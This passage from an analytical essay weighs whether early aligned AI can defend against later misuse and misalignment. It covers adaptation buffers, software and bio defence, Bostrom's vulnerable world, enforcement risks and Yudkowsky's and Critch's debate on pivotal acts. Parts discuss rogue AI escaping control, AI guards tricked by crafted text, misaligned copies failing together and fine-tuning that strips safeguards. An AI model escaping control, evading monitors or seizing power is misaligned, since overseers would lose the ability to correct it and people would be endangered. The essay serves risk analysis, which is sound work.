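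This is a good reason to doubt that public unease would hold the defenders back for long. But it also makes his original picture less reassuring. Several governments might race to expand, each with a strong incentive to deploy systems it has not properly checked, whereas he pictured one rich, aligned civilisation facing a few poor latecomers.

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short and admittedly quick post, turns Barten's worry into a condition for successful defence: defenders must mobilise enough resources to defeat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources they have left alone. If companies, armies and police forces control the defensive AIs and none of them has a mandate to expand into space, a hostile AI that escapes there could use the untouched resources to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth,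 or steer a large meteorite at the planet. The post applies the same condition to weapons that somebody could develop through science the defenders have chosen not to do.

The post calls this a theorem but offers no proof. A commenter disputes the example, objecting that a huge, thin structure in space would be easy to destroy with a cheap projectile from Earth. The general point is still sound, because Shulman's defence depends on the defenders using their head start. If voters, generals or treaties keep aligned AI small, a less restrained system could eventually overtake it.

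### Buying time to adapt

Other replies to premise 4 don't require superintelligence or an empire. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urge governments to reduce the harm an AI capability causes at a given level of spread, because limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. In the model of non-compliance, this means lowering p rather than raising c, the share of actors who follow the rule.

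Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. Keeping track of the few organisations that can train the most advanced systems may be feasible, but keeping a fixed capability away from terrorists gets harder every year as the capability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

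Toner would rather use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited time between when we know what hostile people will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it. Power grid operators could use this time to rework their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive products. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, detect outbreaks earlier and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. Many of these measures don't involve AI.

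The buffer can start before the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, because a good forecast can come before the capability. Governments can also make the buffer end later by delaying the release of open models by a year or two. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

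Toner does not promise that this will work. She doubts society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She limits the argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

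Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rely on similar measures. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as one of the main defences against AI risk. They return to it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access to AI depends on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could break, while resilience spreads defences across society that help wherever an attack comes from.

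Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is automated tools that search programs for flaws. These tools have been far better than unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders still ended up with the advantage, partly because they could test their own systems from the inside. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

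The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case comes from their own account of the economy. They expect AI to change labour markets slowly because organisations take years to rebuild their working practices around a new tool. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip this process, but a hospital improving its security cannot. The same slowness that protects jobs gives attackers a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience needs many agencies, legislators and businesses to act together, which the US government has not been good at.

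People built most past resilience after attacks they survived. For example, computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and engineers then built better operating systems. This history is strong evidence about threats that grow gradually, but weak evidence about a first attack from which nobody recovers.

### What defence needs

An early lead protects defenders against a given kind of attack only if it is longer than the time they need to develop a defence and put it in place everywhere that matters. Even then, it won't protect them if the attack is so cheap to mount and so costly to block that their greater wealth doesn't help.

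Cheap AI makes the second requirement harder to meet. Suppose defenders must spend $1,000 to neutralise each dollar that attackers spend. With $1 trillion a year, they can hold off attacks costing up to $1 billion a year, which 5,000 groups could fund with $200,000 each. If the number of groups doubles and their budgets stay the same, the defenders need another $1 trillion a year.

Some defences avoid this problem because they cost the same no matter how many attackers there are. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software and every user has installed the fix, nobody can exploit that flaw, however many people try. Missile defence, by contrast, needs at least one more interceptor for each incoming missile. The case against premise 4 is much stronger where defences like the software fix exist.

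#### Software

Software repairs are the clearest case of a defence that can protect everyone at once. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that AI probably favours the defender here. When writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing old flaws and adding new features, and even a small charity could have AI security staff on duty around the clock. In the longer run, AI could help with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The essay concedes that AI guards also introduce a weakness, because attackers can trick them with carefully written text.

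The time it takes to deploy fixes limits how much an early lead protects. Selected defenders had roughly five months with Mythos Preview before an open model with similar abilities appeared. They found thousands of flaws in that time, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software's maintainers repair it and users install the repair.

AI may speed up repairs by writing and testing more of them. But publishing a repair can help attackers until users receive it. In Epoch's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built its attacks from fixes that Mozilla had already published.

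Attackers who find an unrepaired flaw must still develop an exploit, a working method of using it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes these two steps, and attackers have exploited only a small percentage of known flaws. But defenders who have the stronger model and use it first can still lose their advantage if repairs take longer than their lead lasts.

#### Biology

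Deployment is even slower in biology because people have to manufacture and install physical things. Creating an attack may also be much easier than finding a cure. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a treatment for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Better air filters and similar barriers could get around this, because they work against pathogens that nobody has identified. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay on a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, points out an inconsistency in many stories of defeat. If the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which only the attacker has advanced technology. It applies less well if AI makes pathogens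 easy to design before it transforms construction, because defenders would have to refit most of the world's buildings while attackers would need a laboratory.

For now, attacks are also hard to carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that, besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to write down. Governments can act on these steps immediately by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. This gives defenders more time than the short lag of open models suggests, at least until robots or commercial laboratories can do the practical work for anyone who asks.

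#### Autonomous AI

A misaligned system that acts for itself is hardest to assess, because the main defence against it is other AI. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* points out that societies deal with murder mainly by relying on police to catch murderers, rather than by giving everyone body armour. In the same way, misaligned weaker AIs may be tolerable as long as the most powerful ones at any given time are aligned.

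Defenders could have the advantage in resources. A rogue system that starts on a few stolen chips has to acquire computing power, money and helpers that others already control, while aligned systems with whole data centres can work full-time to stop it. However, some of these defences need permission as well as ability. Pilz and colleagues note that AI guards might need access to sensitive networks and authority to act without waiting for a human, and that protecting people from AI manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

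Whether an early lead protects against later systems depends largely on whether the defending systems fail independently. Fogelson and colleagues observe that if one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, the least aligned system that anyone can use determines the risk. If aligned systems can combine their strength, average alignment matters more, and the spread of capable AI may even be protective. But if the defenders are all copies of one model, a hidden fault may cause them all to fail together or aid the attack, so a thousand copies do not provide a thousand independent chances to stop it.

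The defence also assumes that the leaders have solved alignment for systems stronger than the ones they are guarding against. Pilz and colleagues consider what happens if they have not. A responsible company that finds its new model uncontrollable would keep it switched off, and it may already have fallen behind by putting safety before capability. Meanwhile, such a model would keep getting cheaper for everyone else to build. The company would have no stronger system that it could safely use for defence, so the only way left to prevent the catastrophe would be to stop others from building the model.

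## The argument as a case of Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what it would take to stop people from causing catastrophes with any dangerous technology, not only AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it has been drawn.

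### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
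- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. Both world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom chose a threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. The first premise of the AI argument requires something worse, a catastrophe from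 which humanity does not recover. The world could therefore be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if that premise were false.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb. Other scientists would make the same discovery, so secrecy would fail, and no government could collect all the glass and batteries. One person might destroy only one city, but hundreds acting separately could devastate civilisation.

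A more destructive technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The most dangerous AI capabilities could therefore threaten civilisation without becoming cheap enough for everyone to use.

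A vulnerability can also end if people invent an affordable defence or lose the ability to cause the harm. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

### Why he turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human range of them.
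3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom finds restricting technological development unpromising as a general solution, because halting all invention would be close to impossible and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this only helps for a while if defence remains harder than attack.

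Changing motives would do surprisingly little against easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one destructive person or many thousands to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the possibilities cover k orders of magnitude, then

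share of risk removed by halving the residual ≈ log₁₀(2) / k ≈ 0.3 / k

This gives 10% for three orders of magnitude and 5% for six. In the earlier model of non-compliance, halving the number of non-compliers roughly halves the yearly hazard. That delays the catastrophe, but if the vulnerability never closes, it hardly changes whether the catastrophe eventually happens.

That leaves policing and governance. Threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far this could go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

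Policing within countries would still not be enough if one state refused to do it, since anyone could prepare an attack there. States might also be the danger themselves, for example if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first. Some vulnerabilities therefore need both policing and global governance, and Bostrom concludes that the world would need much more of each to be able to stabilise itself against vulnerabilities in general.

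The word "general" matters because someone who accepts the AI argument needs a way to control only one technology. Controlling scarce materials has helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states without making everyone wear a camera. Controlling AI might also be much less intrusive than that if AI depends on something scarce.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilisation-ending capabilities are extremely unlikely even without better policing or governance. He also imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust, with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that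 spread across the planet. The example shows that a long safe history can be misleading, though it doesn't show that Earth resembles that planet.

### Careless and malicious actors

Deliberate misuse of cheap AI fits the easy-nukes pattern well, but misalignment fits less well because the person who causes the disaster may not want one.

Other categories of Bostrom's come closer to the argument. In a footnote, he places a race to build superintelligence among the cases where powerful actors have incentives to take dangerous actions. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone willing to take a greater risk. He also describes accidents in which even well-coordinated people go ahead because they have misjudged the danger. He notes that greater caution by the first developer could prevent such an accident, but only if less cautious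 actors did not rush in afterward, which is very close to the argument that one correction is not enough.

| Source of danger | Who causes it | Why they go ahead | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes or deliberate misuse of AI | A few people who want destruction | The disaster is their goal | Interception, or denying them the means |
| A race between leading developers | Companies or states under pressure | They expect a rival to go ahead anyway | An agreement that each side can verify |
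| Careless use of misaligned AI | Anyone who underestimates the danger | They expect the system to be safe and useful | Better information, safer methods, legal liability |

A safety rule has to cover far more people if it must guard against carelessness as well as malice. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want destruction. Suppose 5,000 people can build a dangerous system. At one in a million, the expected number in the residual is 0.005, whereas if 10% are careless, there are 500 careless builders. Malice may matter sooner than the 0.005 suggests, since people who want destruction look for the means, as Aum Shinrikyo did. But carelessness can be a serious problem with only a few dozen developers, long before the general public has the capability.

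However, nobody gains from losing control of an AI system, so Carlsmith hopes that better information or a ready-made safety technique could lead some reckless developers to act more safely. Fines and lawsuits also deter a company that wants to stay in business more than someone who wants to end the world. For misalignment, then, compliance could rise substantially without anything like the Panopticon.

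Persuasion will not always work, because a developer can gain from taking the risk even though it would lose from the disaster. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. AI developers who distrust their rivals could reason the same way, and better information about the risk would not remove that distrust.

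Persuasion alone is also unlikely to bring the near-total compliance needed once there are thousands of developers, because every newcomer would need convincing too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that proliferation gives terrorists and rogue states more chances for misuse, and that it makes loss of control more likely because a coordinated pause has to include more developers.

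Even a careful developer may never finish making a system safe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something triggered it. Only a small minority of the possible futures it maps stay safe for a system's entire period of service. It considers avoiding the state of vulnerability implausible under economic and strategic pressure, so safeguards would have to restrain each system for as long as it runs. On this view, a developer who complies at launch can still become careless later.

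### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Nielsen thinks the debate over whether AI will escape human control has distracted people from the power that superintelligence would give to anyone or anything that wielded it. People who find a rogue AI implausible tend to dismiss the whole risk, while those who take the idea seriously tend to work on alignment, which he thinks may make matters worse.

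His first reason is that alignment is unstable. The knowledge of viruses that a model needs to design gene therapies includes much of what makes a virus dangerous. Biology is the same for everyone, but people have to agree on which answers a model should withhold, and armies, companies and open-source groups will disagree. A developer can also reuse the methods behind a safe model to build a less restricted one. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an open model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. This is good evidence that safeguards are cheap to remove, but making a model more helpful is still far from producing a working weapon.

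Nielsen's second reason is that alignment research speeds up AI. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano began developing a way to train models on human feedback, which became an important alignment method. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and this method helped make ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. That success helped set off a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work market-supplied safety, since companies pay for whatever makes their products acceptable. They have much less reason to pay for protecting the rest of the world from what others do with the same knowledge.

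The history supports his claim about this one method, which was unusually useful commercially. His broader argument is that researchers should mostly avoid alignment because companies will supply plenty of it anyway. But if that is true, one more alignment researcher will not speed up AI much either. His argument also depends on premise 4, because alignment would be well worth doing if the first aligned systems could protect everyone.

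Nielsen added his own critique of the essay in June 2025. He clarified that he does want AI systems to be aligned, but as a means to safety rather than as the main goal. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes had objected that if one superintelligence ends up in control of everything (a singleton), the outcome depends entirely on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and a well-funded one. He suspects that alignment work has made a singleton possible sooner but less likely overall, and he admits that the issue is complicated.

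Nielsen concedes more in two other places. He says that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, but laws and institutions improved. He also says that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, so it would not be the cheap and easy "recipe for ruin" that his version of the vulnerable world requires. (Bostrom's version also covers expensive technologies.) Nielsen thinks that cheap superintelligence would probably follow, which means he assumes premise 2.

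In his follow-up *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

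Nielsen's new example of a weak safeguard is Evo 2, an open biological model trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, out of the training data, so the model was very bad at generating human viruses. But they warned that further training might undo this protection, and Nielsen is nearly certain that it would. Gene therapy gives companies a legitimate reason to try such training. This weakens the case for leaving dangerous material out of training data, at least where others can easily put it back.

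He compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe. Societies control fire with building materials, alarms, inspections and fire services, on which the United States spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he writes, civilisation must solve the alignment problem "over and over again", and any society that replaced humans would have to do the same with its own successors. If he is right, permanently controlling AI would not be enough, since other technologies could create the same problem. But he thinks that people will never invent most possible technologies, so institutions can influence which dangers arise.

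### Doubts about the trend

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson had not seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, though many people in technology believed they were. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. An index of weapons' theoretical lethality put nuclear bombs about level with the AK-47 rifle per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

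This is a good objection to the claim that the world has been getting steadily more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose black ball could arrive without a trend leading up to it. The history of attacks is also weak evidence about misaligned AI, where the danger comes from people who never meant to attack anyone.

Hanson also worries that reasoning from unlikely, extreme scenarios makes bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Bostrom looks for new reasons to want more governance but says almost nothing about its drawbacks, on the grounds that they are well known. Hanson thinks there may be new drawbacks too, which would deserve the same attention.

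### The cost of enforcement without an end date

One such drawback is that strong enforcement could create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković warns in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that expanding surveillance could lead to creeping totalitarianism, which would radicalise more people and seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If policing stops 90% of attacks but repression makes ten times as many people attempt them, the number of successful attacks stays the same. But a novel can't be used to measure how strong the effect is, and the effect would apply more to malicious actors than to careless ones.

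Ćirković would rather map possible technologies, to find the black balls before anyone draws them, and help people leave extremist movements. Such a map would help less with AI than with an unforeseen invention, because many companies are already trying to build the systems in question and know that others consider them dangerous.

A global enforcer could also outlast its purpose. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian regimes survive only if they can find loyal successors. Contact with freer countries demoralises those successors, but a regime that cuts off contact falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that he had long worried that a world government might decay or destroy civilisation, but now worries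 more about a competent one with bad goals. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might prevent rivals from arising while humanity dwindled to extinction.

How much this matters depends on how long enforcement lasts. In the earlier example, five non-compliers created a yearly hazard of 4.9% and left an 8% chance of surviving 50 years. Suppose that a global enforcer cuts the hazard to 0.1%, but has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance of avoiding both disasters is about 89% over 20 years, 74% over 50 years and 5% over 500 years. Enforcement is still far better than nothing in this example, but five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the enforcer. If the original hazard were only 0.05% a year, the enforcer would be ten times as dangerous as the problem it was meant to solve. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities,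 and a tyranny, unlike extinction, might eventually end.

Bostrom has several replies. The power he has in mind would cover only disputes that could devastate civilisation and acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. A state could build the surveillance system in advance but leave it mostly unused. He admits that this carries some risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Using the system might also require permission from each of several independent bodies. Ćirković, despite his warnings, partly defends Bostrom, arguing that the measures Bostrom suggests increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

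Nielsen wants surveillance whose limits do not depend on trusting an authority. For example, cryptography could let a company check an order for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the order, or let inspectors confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. He says nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone could enforce global limits on AI without watching all uses of it, and suggests that the United States focus on domestic governance.

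History also suggests that the early preparation Bostrom prefers is unlikely. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as when the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. Bostrom similarly observes that decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. But he concludes that waiting is dangerous, because a new vulnerability might allow only days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. If both are right, governments will probably create an enforcer in a hurry after a disaster, when people are least inclined to insist on limits to its power.

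In principle, enforcement could end once the vulnerability closes. But someone would have to decide when that had happened, and an enforcer would have an interest in deciding that it had not. If the enforcer's powers had a fixed expiry date, it would need national governments to renew them, but this would protect people only while those governments were still strong enough to refuse.

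## Pivotal acts: ending the problem with one intervention

Near-universal compliance is hard to sustain, and a global enforcer with no end date could become a danger itself. A single intervention might avoid both problems. If the first developer to build a safe AGI used it to take away everyone else's ability to build an unsafe one, the number of careless or hostile people would no longer matter. In the model of non-compliance, the number of capable non-compliers would fall to zero without anyone having to persuade them to comply.

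### The definition

Yudkowsky wrote up the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he published background reading on AI alignment. The entry defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The forum user Raemon, in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, thinks most people learned the term later from context and never read the entry.

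Yudkowsky called this a guarded definition, meaning one that people should take care not to stretch, and he expected them to be tempted. A researcher with a grant to prevent extinction might prefer to write an easier paper about driverless trucks and unemployment. She could then argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Almost any work can be linked to human survival this way, so the definition covers only events that change the whole situation.

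One of the entry's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each of them could do 10,000 years of work in the time a rival developer did one, though they might still never solve alignment. An AI that could only prove mathematical theorems would not qualify. It might help alignment research a little, but developers would go on competing as before.

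"Pivotal" originally covered both good events and terrible ones, such as an AI wiping out humanity. By late 2021, researchers used it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good outcome much more likely. In this debate it usually means stopping anyone from building an unsafe AI. Some people use it more loosely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies it to significantly advancing safety research with the help of a predictive model, and Raemon complains that people apply it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

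### Why Yudkowsky thinks the act must be so powerful

Item 6 of *AGI Ruin* builds on the claim that a harmless system does nothing to stop the next laboratory from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky argues that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for some very large task that prevents the others from destroying the world. The developers therefore have to align a system strong enough for that task, not just a weak one.

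His usual example is "burn all GPUs", though he says he would not want anyone to do it. Microscopic machines would have to hunt down every GPU in a complicated world, which would make the system needlessly hard to align. He says the example slightly overestimates the power the real task would take. All the pivotal acts he knows of are outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can propose in public and still be taken seriously, so he chose one he could honestly say he did not advocate.

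He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how someone could use each one to align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. In his view, many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because the resulting system would be too weak for the job or the method would not align anything that strong. But readers cannot check his estimate of the power required without knowing which acts he has in mind. If one of them needed far less power than burning all GPUs, a proposal could fail the test and still be good enough.

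In item 7 he argues that nobody has found a weak pivotal act because none exists. A weak act would need an AI that is "passively safe", meaning harmless because it lacks the ability to do serious damage. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People cannot stop all dangerous AI projects today, because those who run the projects do not want to stop and are about as capable as those who would stop them.
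2. An AI that changed this would have to do things that people could not work out how to do themselves.
3. An AI that can overpower everyone else's projects in this way is not harmless through weakness.
4. So any AI that can carry out a pivotal act is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it.

He contrasts burning GPUs with having GPT-4 make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He says the arguments might improve public debate, but that another company could still destroy the world six months later, or an open-source group a year later.

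Yudkowsky's list includes other reasons the task is hard. He compares a running pivotal system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators maintain the design that keeps it safe. The developers also couldn't practise the act a thousand times, because people would notice the first attempt to burn all GPUs. The system would have to learn to behave safely on easier tasks and then keep doing so on this one. He would nonetheless accept an AGI that completed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

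The step from 1 to 2 is the most doubtful. People may fail to stop dangerous projects because they distrust each other or do not believe in the danger, and an AI could help with either problem without being able to overpower anyone. The forum user lc argues in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that pausing AI progress and killing everyone on the planet require different skills. An AI might therefore be able to help convince legislators of the danger well before it could take over. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that such help has no guaranteed result, but neither does building a system powerful enough to burn all GPUs.

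How evenly AI abilities develop also matters. lc observes that when companies spend more on training a particular skill, models improve at that skill much faster than at others. If so, developers might build a system that is very good at something useful but poor at seizing power. A commenter replies that this works only slightly beyond the frontier, because large advances between model generations tend to improve many abilities at once.

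### Whether one act can meet a permanent requirement

Suppose that an act destroys 99.9% of the world's AI chips and the surviving stock then doubles every year. The stock would take ten years to recover. If developers also learned each year to train the same model with a third of the previous year's compute, which is the low end of the estimates of algorithmic progress, the dangerous model would be within reach again in less than four years. That estimate may be too short, because research might slow down with so few chips for experiments, but developers would still have the methods they already knew.

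A better-designed act might last longer. According to Barten, Yudkowsky later suggested subtly changing all GPUs so that nobody could use them to build an AGI. But people could design new chips, so the AI would have to keep watching for them and intervening. As a permanent enforcer, it would still have to stop every unsafe developer, and it would have the same risk of outlasting its purpose as a human enforcer.

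The alternative is to buy enough time for a lasting solution. A commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explains that a delay can count as a pivotal act if it comes with a way of turning the extra years into permanent safety. A six-year delay is enough if a second plan is sure to work within six years. Otherwise, people must be able to extend the delay for as long as they need. Another commenter's default plan is to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time. He expects the problem to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not so easy that a company could solve it during a six-month lead over its rivals.

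The value of a fixed delay depends on how quickly researchers find the solution. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each year, six years would give them a 26% chance of success, ten years 40% and fifty years 92%. The solution would also have to work for everyone who later built an AGI, or keep careless builders from causing harm.

#### Internal time pressure

Even unlimited time might not be enough if the people who have it disagree. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* argues this with a deliberately favourable story. A group keeps improving a method of making humans smarter and, as a precaution, gives each new version to only a quarter of its members. They build a limited AI that runs their minds as software, permanently removes the threat from rival projects, and keeps everyone calm and sane. If a majority votes for it, they may also launch a "Sovereign AI", a much more ambitious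 system that would act on a goal they chose.

The newest and smartest members then discover that the latest improvement has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away these members' say in the project, so the newest members have a reason to push for an immediate launch, using a popular design that nobody has properly examined. They might well persuade the rest, because they are the smartest people in the group.

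A second version is more convincing because it depends only on ordinary politics, not on enhanced minds. Suppose an ordinary population controls the limited AI and can launch a Sovereign AI only with a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has that majority now but is losing support every year. That side may launch its preferred design while it still can, even if it would have liked more time to check the design.

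Hurrying is risky because a serious flaw can go unnoticed for years. The post's example is Parliamentarian CEV, a well-known proposal for deciding what a Sovereign AI should aim at by combining people's wishes. It turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and the more harm they wanted to inflict, the more influence they gained. Someone who launched an AI with that goal would have produced a horrible outcome even if the AI had pursued the goal exactly as specified.

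The post shows that internal pressure is possible, but not how likely it is. A rough calculation suggests that even modest pressure would matter. If each year there is a 5% chance of finding a lasting solution and a 3% chance that some faction launches a flawed system, the solution comes first only a little more than 60% of the time, even with no outside rivals and no deadline.

A commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. The author replied that Arbital's own example of the uploaded researchers works the same way as the AI in the story. The objection may be right about what "pivotal act" means, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to act, because the developer cannot know in advance whether the act will buy enough time.

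### Critch on what the intention does to a laboratory

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts much of the case for dramatic change, agreeing that if the world lets other AGI projects run after the first safe one, somebody will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction. He objects to a single company planning to prevent this by force, because the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out.

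If a laboratory intends to burn the world's GPUs, its rivals have reason to fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, so they become more desperate to build AGI first and perform their own version of the act. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Critch points out that its chief executive would then have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and turn an AGI against the company. Once the laboratory had the technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

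Critch thinks the company does not have to do everything alone. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help with regulation. He even supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, as long as AGI companies are not the ones planning to do it.

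He gives no case of a laboratory that went wrong in this way, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would matter even if Yudkowsky were right that somebody must perform a pivotal act, because a plan that depends on the first AGI being safe is seriously weakened if it makes everyone hurry.

Instead, Critch proposes a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each contribute part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet far more secure and include a network of devices that can disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI by sending out electromagnetic pulses. One group could design the devices and others could install them in their own jurisdictions. He expects the change to cause less alarm because it would come in pieces, but admits it would require solving many coordination problems.

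Replying in the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run these devices and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence Critch imagined against countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing their leaders with drones. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". Other commenters asked what would happen if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia and the system was in the United States. One suspected that any system complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI could also be hacked.

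These are serious problems for the immune system, but they don't address the point about who should act. If several governments openly agreed on the force they would use, the plan could still be frightening, but rivals would know its terms and could negotiate over them. Nobody could negotiate with a company that kept its plan secret until it could carry it out.

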